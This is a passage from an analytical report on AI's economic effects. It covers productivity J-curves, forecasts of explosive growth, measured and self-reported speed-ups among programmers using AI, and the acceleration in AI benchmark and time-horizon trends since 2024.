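None of this fully explains why computers took so long to show up in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian, suggested in 1990 that they would repeat the history of the electric motor, which raised factory productivity only in the 1920s, decades after its invention. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later turned this idea of delay into a model of measurement error called the productivity J-curve.

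A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain people and redesign their work. This takes working hours, which the statistics count, but produces know-how and new procedures, which they mostly don't count as output. For example, a firm might have 100 employees who make 100 units a year. If it buys a new computer system and assigns ten of them to spend a year rebuilding its procedures, output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, though the true improvement is 10%. The statistics first understate the gain and then overstate it, which gives the curve its dip and subsequent climb.

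For a whole economy, the dip in *growth* lasts only while this hidden investment is rising as a share of output. If it climbs from zero to 3% of output over five years and then stays there, measured growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year too low during those five years, but not afterward. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that the level of US productivity in 2017 would be about 16% above the official figure if the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software were counted. They inferred the size of those investments largely from firms' stock market values, so errors in share prices would affect the estimate.

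Michael Kiley had made a similar argument in 1999, and his estimate for computer hardware was the negative one. He assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work, and concluded that the disruption had outweighed the benefits since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel accepted that such disruption occurs but thought he had exaggerated it. His model required the costs of support and training to drop sharply once the investment boom ended, whereas in their experience even old computer systems needed constant attention.

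If the J-curve is roughly right, missing productivity gains are weak evidence against a new technology, because a useful technology that requires a lot of reorganisation will produce poor figures in its early years, just as a useless one will. Solow's remark was accurate in 1987, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have missed the acceleration eight years later. However, the same reasoning can excuse any disappointing technology indefinitely unless its defenders say how large the hidden investment is and when it should raise measured productivity. Oliner and Sichel explain the small gains from computers before 1995 without hidden investment, since equipment that earns 1.4% of national income can't add much to growth however fast it improves.

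## Forecasts of explosive economic growth from AI

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will replace workers altogether, whereas the computers that raised US productivity growth still needed people to operate them. "Explosive" usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every two years and eight months.

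### If machines replace workers

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restart the acceleration that the demographic transition had ended, because an economy can build more AI workers whenever it has money to invest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the argument into two equations:

$$Y = AK^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}.$$

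Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is technology, $K$ is the stock of machines (including AI workers) and $I$ is investment in research. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps.

Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research. In the long run, technology improves by a factor of $2^{\lambda/\phi}$, which is about 1.25 under a widely used estimate of 0.32 for $\lambda/\phi$ in the United States. If doubling the machines also doubles output at any given level of technology, total output becomes 2.5 times as large from twice the inputs. Reinvesting that output raises the growth rate again, as in the population formula of 1960. Growth accelerates in this way whenever $\lambda/\phi + \beta$ is greater than 1, where $2^\beta$ is the factor by which doubling the machines alone multiplies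 output. With the US estimate, doubling the machines needs to raise output by only a little over 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that cheap AI workers could cause explosive growth even without new inventions. They assumed that AI software will one day be as efficient as the human brain. At 2023 prices, the hardware to do one person's work would then cost about $15,000, roughly a tenth of what an average American worker produces in a year. If people reinvested 20% of output in AI workers and the equipment they use, the economy would grow by 30% a year.

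That result depends on the hardware lasting. If AI chips wore out at 30% a year, the rate Oliner and Sichel used for personal computers, and other capital at 5%, the same model would give growth of only about 10% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu held chip prices constant, and cheaper chips would raise growth again.

They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson had tentatively said 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Their main doubts were about regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and the speed of automation. They also warned that the forecast uses growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

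### When only half the work becomes free

Both arguments assume that AI can do nearly all work. If AI can do only some of the work, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input replaces another. An input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending if $\sigma$ is above 1 and a shrinking share if $\sigma$ is below 1. In the second case, most spending goes to whatever is still scarce.

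Take an economy of 100 workers, with 50 doing one half of the tasks and 50 doing the other half. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amount of work done in each half, both starting at 1. Output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

which also starts at 1. Now AI does the first half for nothing and in unlimited amounts. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponents on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are −1, so the first term vanishes and output becomes $2x_2$. It has doubled. When the 50 displaced workers move over to the other tasks, $x_2$ doubles as well and output reaches 4.

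| Elasticity of substitution | Output before the workers move | Output after they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. A fourfold rise in output adds less than 5% a year to growth if it is spread over thirty years, but 32% a year if it takes only five. The faster rise would count as explosive while it lasted, though it is only a one-time shift in the level of output. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that rapid automation could cause such a surge.

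### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have made the most detailed recent case for a low ceiling on economic growth from AI. They call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links", and use computing as an example. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones notes that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who use these computers are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

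Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft from March, first estimated how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines then improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its multifactor productivity growth up to 2023. The weakest step is the list of tasks that firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement "heroic".

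In the model's projections, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation helps produce ideas that lead to more automation, but it explodes only after the last weak links are gone.

However, AI may eventually do the remaining tasks too. In the example above, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of all tasks for free and every worker moves to the rest. Output is then $1/(1-f)^2$, which is 4 when AI does half the tasks, 100 when it does 90% and 10,000 when it does 99%. Nearly all of the gain comes at the end, so people who forecast explosive growth should also expect small effects in the early years.

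Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which delays the large gains. The disagreement is mostly about how long that takes. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

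New tasks may also appear as old ones disappear, which would keep people employed in work that is still scarce. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes this as a race between automating tasks and inventing them. He thought automation would outpace invention if machines became truly superintelligent, because they would take over the job of automating tasks. That seems right if such machines can also do physical work and customers accept them in place of people. AI that is superhuman only at computer work would still leave weak links.

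### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, an earlier draft by William Nordhaus (2015), turned the argument into predictions that anyone can check against published statistics. Nordhaus modelled an economy with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. He set the elasticity of substitution between them at 1.25 and assumed that technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth then "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. Growth accelerates only because machines make up a growing share of the economy.

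Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity and looked for seven signs in US data that one was approaching. The first concerns what consumers buy, and the rest concern production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest | That share fell slightly between 1929 and 2012 | No |
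| Productivity growth rises | Multifactor productivity grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward drift | No |
| Capital's share of income climbs towards 100% | It rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Relative to wages, they fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | No |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in every period after 1960 | No |
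| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of the stock in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Real wage growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 | No |

Even the two positive results suggested a long wait. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. He extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The other positive result, for information capital, implied a wait of more than a century, and computers and similar equipment had fallen since 1990 from 4.5% of the capital stock to 3.7%.

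The 2017 revision replaced the tests for wages and capital prices with two others. The first looked for hidden gains from information technology in the productivity of other industries and found none. The second estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The estimate was close to 1, but too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1, and Nordhaus concluded that "the data speak softly if at all". Jones and Tonetti's elasticity below 1 doesn't contradict this, because it is between different tasks rather than between capital and labour. Firms may easily replace a worker with a machine at one task, yet be unable to make up for another task that nobody does. The final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), appeared in an economics journal.

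These tests may respond late because they look for the effects of machines that have already replaced many workers. The capital share and productivity figures would look the same whether or not someone was a year away from an AI that could do most jobs. Commenters in a forum thread about the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, also objected that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions.

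The straight-line extrapolation also makes the wait look longer. By a rough calculation from Nordhaus's equations, capital's share should grow by a steady percentage, and so gain more percentage points each year. If the rise he measured continued that way, the share would reach 80% in the early 2070s, almost thirty years sooner than the straight line implies. The tests are still useful evidence against the claim that decades of progress in computing were already pushing the economy into explosive growth, but they were unlikely to give much warning of an abrupt change in what AI can do.

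### The indicators in late 2026

US productivity growth has picked up. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is faster than the average of 1.6% a year since 2007, but slightly slower than the average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 (ITIF, *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, 2025).

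How much of the improvement comes from AI is disputed. In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because firms were reaching the rising part of the J-curve. But four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which makes a large national effect in 2025 hard to believe. The economists do expect large and lasting effects later.

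Capital's share of income has kept rising. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, labour's share in nonfarm business fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves about 46% for capital. Labour's share probably fell further in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, and labour's share shrinks whenever those costs rise more slowly than prices. But labour's share began falling long before generative AI, and capital's share is still far below 80%.

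Investment has changed the most. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates that the planned construction would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, making it a bigger boom than the railways or electrification. This should raise information capital's share of the capital stock, as a singularity would require. But other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

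Demand from AI companies has pushed up the price of memory chips, whereas Nordhaus's model predicts falling prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that consumer electronics are getting more expensive as a result. Carollo and colleagues find the increases large enough to raise headline inflation. The shortage may pass as chipmakers expand, but for now it is a bottleneck of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

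### How much growth comes from building data centres

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how large the US economy would have been without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But Furman assumes that about three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP, which is also his estimate of how much the boom raised GDP. Since the extra spending began in mid-2024, his estimate implies that it added less than 0.15 percentage points a year to growth.

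The rise in AI companies' share prices made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Including this extra spending, the total effect on GDP is about 0.6%. Furman says these figures come from a single model. They measure demand and leave out any productivity gains from *using* AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". If construction stopped rising, its contribution to growth would fade. If the boom and the stock gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

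So far, AI has raised US output slightly, mostly because companies are spending money on it. A country could get the same boost from building railways or bridges. Explosive growth would have to come from what the data centres produce.

### The spread of forecasts

Even economists' cautious estimates of how much AI will add to growth over the next decade differ by a factor of seven or more. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7. After ten years, AI would make the economy up to 1% larger in the first case and about 7% larger in the second. Ten years of 30% growth would bring the economy to nearly fourteen times its starting size.

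Both estimates date from before AI systems could work on software for hours without help, so they may be too low. But even several times higher, they would still be far from explosive growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, is more hopeful and sees the potential for "massive productivity gains" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Jones and Tonetti's model gives very different results in its two scenarios, 2.5% growth in 2075 and infinite income around 2060.

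Technology companies' spending gives some idea of what they expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the companies' planned investment through 2027 is consistent with a possible boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is a very large bet on a single sector. Whether a boom there would raise growth in the rest of the economy depends on the tasks that AI still can't do.

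## Felt and measured speed-ups among programmers using AI

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI for much of their job, and many say it makes them several times faster. In 2025 METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, tested beliefs like this by timing programmers' work. AI slowed down the programmers in its trial, though they thought it had saved them time.

### The 2025 trial

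For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that the projects needed, and each task took about two hours.

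The programmers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished tasks, but AI can raise both without making programmers more productive, for example by writing longer code. To avoid this problem, METR had the programmers define each task before the coin flip and then measured how long it took.

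They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and their view changed little after months of using it.

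In METR's screen recordings, programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. The result therefore applies to early-2025 tools in a setting where AI had little to add, and they thought that people starting small new projects might well have gained. The result is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, but the gap between belief and measurement is of more lasting interest. The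 programmers believed that tasks took 20% less time with AI, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. The tasks actually took 19% more time, or 0.84 times the speed, so the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

### The follow-up, and the people who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. The first trial's interval, from 2% to 39% *more* time, overlaps the one for the returning programmers, so their apparent improvement is also uncertain.

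METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have made them do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by staying away.

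Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving across all ten is 20%. If the programmer keeps those last two tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5%.

This argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial gives reason to doubt that, but they seem to have had some idea. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where programmers had expected AI to save substantially more time. The difference is modest, though the most extreme tasks may be missing from the data.

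Timing tasks had also become harder, because people worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

### Speed and value in the 2026 surveys

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

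Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week goes at the usual pace, the week's work would have taken

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

weeks without AI. The academic can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9, even if the website hardly matters. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. For forecasting AI progress, the gain in value is the closest of the three to what matters.

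Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. METR could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the 2025 trial made them more accurate, or just more cautious.

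Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The programmers in that trial made a similar estimate and were wrong, but the respondents were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove that they were wrong too.

Transcripts of people's work with an AI rely less on memory than self-reports do. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because they leave out work done without AI and include work that nobody would have done by hand. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its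 own estimates of saved engineering time. When several of the METR staff estimated their own savings over a few days, every estimate was lower than the judge's. Self-reported savings are therefore not always higher than measured ones, though these reports came from people who work at METR.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives larger figures from inside the company. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May.

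Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. It also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the poll's fourfold figure, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and it cites METR's research on overestimation. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and judged it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

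One of Anthropic's examples shows how large time savings can overstate value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were surely useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so evidently nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

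### From code to research output

Even if every new line is as good as the old ones, eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and talk to one another. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate the total effect. (He presented it as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagreed.) If $C$ is the amount of code, $R$ is the amount of everything else and $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI, research output is

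$$Y = C^{\beta} R^{1-\beta}.$$

Kwa assumed that coding took half the time and that AI didn't help with anything else. When $C$ rises 8-fold and $R$ stays the same, a researcher's output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. This is the same increase as if everyone worked 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but Kwa found that other values give almost the same answer. If the elasticity is 0.5, other work soon becomes the bottleneck and researchers should move their time there. To still produce eight times the code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time they saved would raise total output 2.75 times. If the elasticity is 2, they should spend more time coding, so each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive to produce eight times the code, and total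 output rises 2.9 times.

The weaker assumptions are about the code itself and how people use their time. The table uses Kwa's formula and changes one of these assumptions at a time, except in the fifth row.

| Assumption | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| Coding was half the job and all code counts equally | 2.8 times |
| Coding was 30% of the job | 1.9 times |
| Coding was 70% of the job | 4.3 times |
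| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing | 2.1 times |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code is nearly worthless | 1.6 times |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.2 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's 2025 trial, where programmers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. It is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, and describes older models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and has more than tripled since. The fifth row is close to an objection by Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial and thought the real increase in useful code might be nearer 2.5 times. Kwa's estimate also falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code.

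He also assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. That assumption makes the estimate stable, but people may write extra code because it is easy and fun. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers would never want more than twice as much code as before. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence against such a strict bottleneck, but a sceptic could take it as evidence that much of the code is surplus. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time, and on what happens to the code they write, would help settle which reading is right.

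Data from ordinary software development suggest that much of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. These figures imply an exponent in Kwa's formula of roughly 0.25 for releases and 0.4 for projects, so eight times as much code would bring 1.7 times as many releases or 2.3 times as many projects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed revision. Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck. However, counting releases misses any improvement in what each one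 contains, and research code often doesn't need to be released.

### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, begins by noting that the poll is ambiguous. "Four times" could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. It could also mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast at all their work, including meetings. The second claim is much stronger, because people with AI choose tasks that suit it.

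Greenblatt's best guess for the second measure was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He argued that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, even after allowing for the computing power that research also needs. That is close to a doubling, but Anthropic had said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. The company's position therefore makes little sense if the poll's fourfold figure refers to Greenblatt's second measure.

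He said his guess was imprecise and that he had low confidence in it. He also made it before Anthropic published the eightfold figure, so it isn't a response to Kwa, whose central estimate is about 2.5 times. Both estimates are of researchers' output, not of Anthropic's overall pace of progress, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) puts at about twice that of a year earlier.

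### How far to discount self-reports

The 2025 trial is the obvious basis for discounting reported speed-ups, and the discount can be applied in two ways. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, and dividing Anthropic's median speed-up of 4 times by that factor gives 2.7. They also underestimated the time tasks took with AI, as a share of the time without it, by 39 percentage points. Someone who is 4 times as fast needs 25% of the old time, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, a speed-up of 1.6 times. One trial that found a small effect can't show which method is right for large effects.

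The size of the error has probably changed too. A programmer can easily mistake a slightly slower afternoon for a slightly faster one, but is much less likely to be wrong about whether a 20-hour job took two hours. People also have more experience with the tools now, and some have heard about the 2025 result. But the programmers in that trial had fixed their tasks in advance, so their error did not include the value of work they would otherwise have skipped. Such work has become a larger source of error as AI has made it quick to do, and running several agents at once makes time harder to judge.

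In the spring of 2026, AI seems most likely to have raised the total output of Anthropic's researchers by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, roughly half the median self-report. METR's value figures of 1.4 to 2 times need a smaller cut because the questions already exclude part of the exaggeration. A gain of zero is hard to reconcile with so many programmers refusing $50 an hour to work without AI, though some may have refused because they found the work more pleasant with it.

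METR has since tried a design in which everyone gets AI, so nobody needs to refuse to take part. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the change of model alone. The task had a clear numerical goal, which suits AI unusually well. But if even part of that gain carries over to ordinary work, surveys from early 2026 already understate how much programmers gain from the best tools.

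## The faster rise in AI test scores since 2024

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems that show what AI systems can do by themselves, whereas surveys and timed trials show how much people gain from using them. Scores on the broadest measures have risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before, which is the clearest acceleration anyone has measured in AI. People still dispute how far it extends beyond programming and mathematics, and whether the pace rose again in spring 2026.

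### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark soon wears out. At first every model scores near zero, and later the best models all score near 100%, so the test shows progress only in between. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combined nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from the scoring of exams. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and assumes that

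$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from METR's formula. In the ECI, a whole benchmark takes the place of a question.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%. If $a$ is 1, the newer model is 2 units more able, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. The newer model scores only 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's ability. A third model that scores 50% on the hard test is therefore another 2 units more able. The first and third models are 4 units apart, though they never took the same test. Epoch sets the size of a point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

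METR's time horizon uses the same curve, but METR measures the difficulty of most tasks by timing people, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating before it fits the curve.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

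METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are rough, but the errors affect the individual time horizons more than the trend. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Giving harder tasks to more skilled people could still distort the trend by making long tasks look shorter than they are, and the published data aren't enough to tell whether METR did this.

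### The break in 2024

Epoch AI reported that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, and dated that change to October 2024. The April date is imprecise because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain and because, as Epoch AI acknowledged, its research on detecting accelerations had focused on a single sudden break, when a real one might be gradual.

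METR's first paper on time horizons (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks and 165 days on the old ones. Most of the models were the same, so much of that difference came from the choice of tasks. But even 165 days, or about five and a half months, is clearly shorter than seven months.

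### Eight curves and unseen data

Flexible curves have an advantage in fitting past data, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

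| Curve | What it implies about the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One constant gain for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Changes once, or never, as the data suggest |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a speed set by an adjustable exponent |
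| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

For the ECI, Epoch first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test. This is close to the task a forecaster would have faced at the time.

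Other trend shapes predicted better than the single straight line on three of the four measures. Two separate lines did best across those three, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump (a level shift, in the report's terms) and a trend two to three times as steep (a trend break). But several of the steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the study shows that progress sped up but not which curve it now follows.

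The two-line curve also relied on hindsight that no forecaster in 2024 would have had, since Epoch chose to separate reasoning models after their scores had jumped. Kahn and Rich likewise designed their productivity model after the break it detected, and it did badly on the next break.

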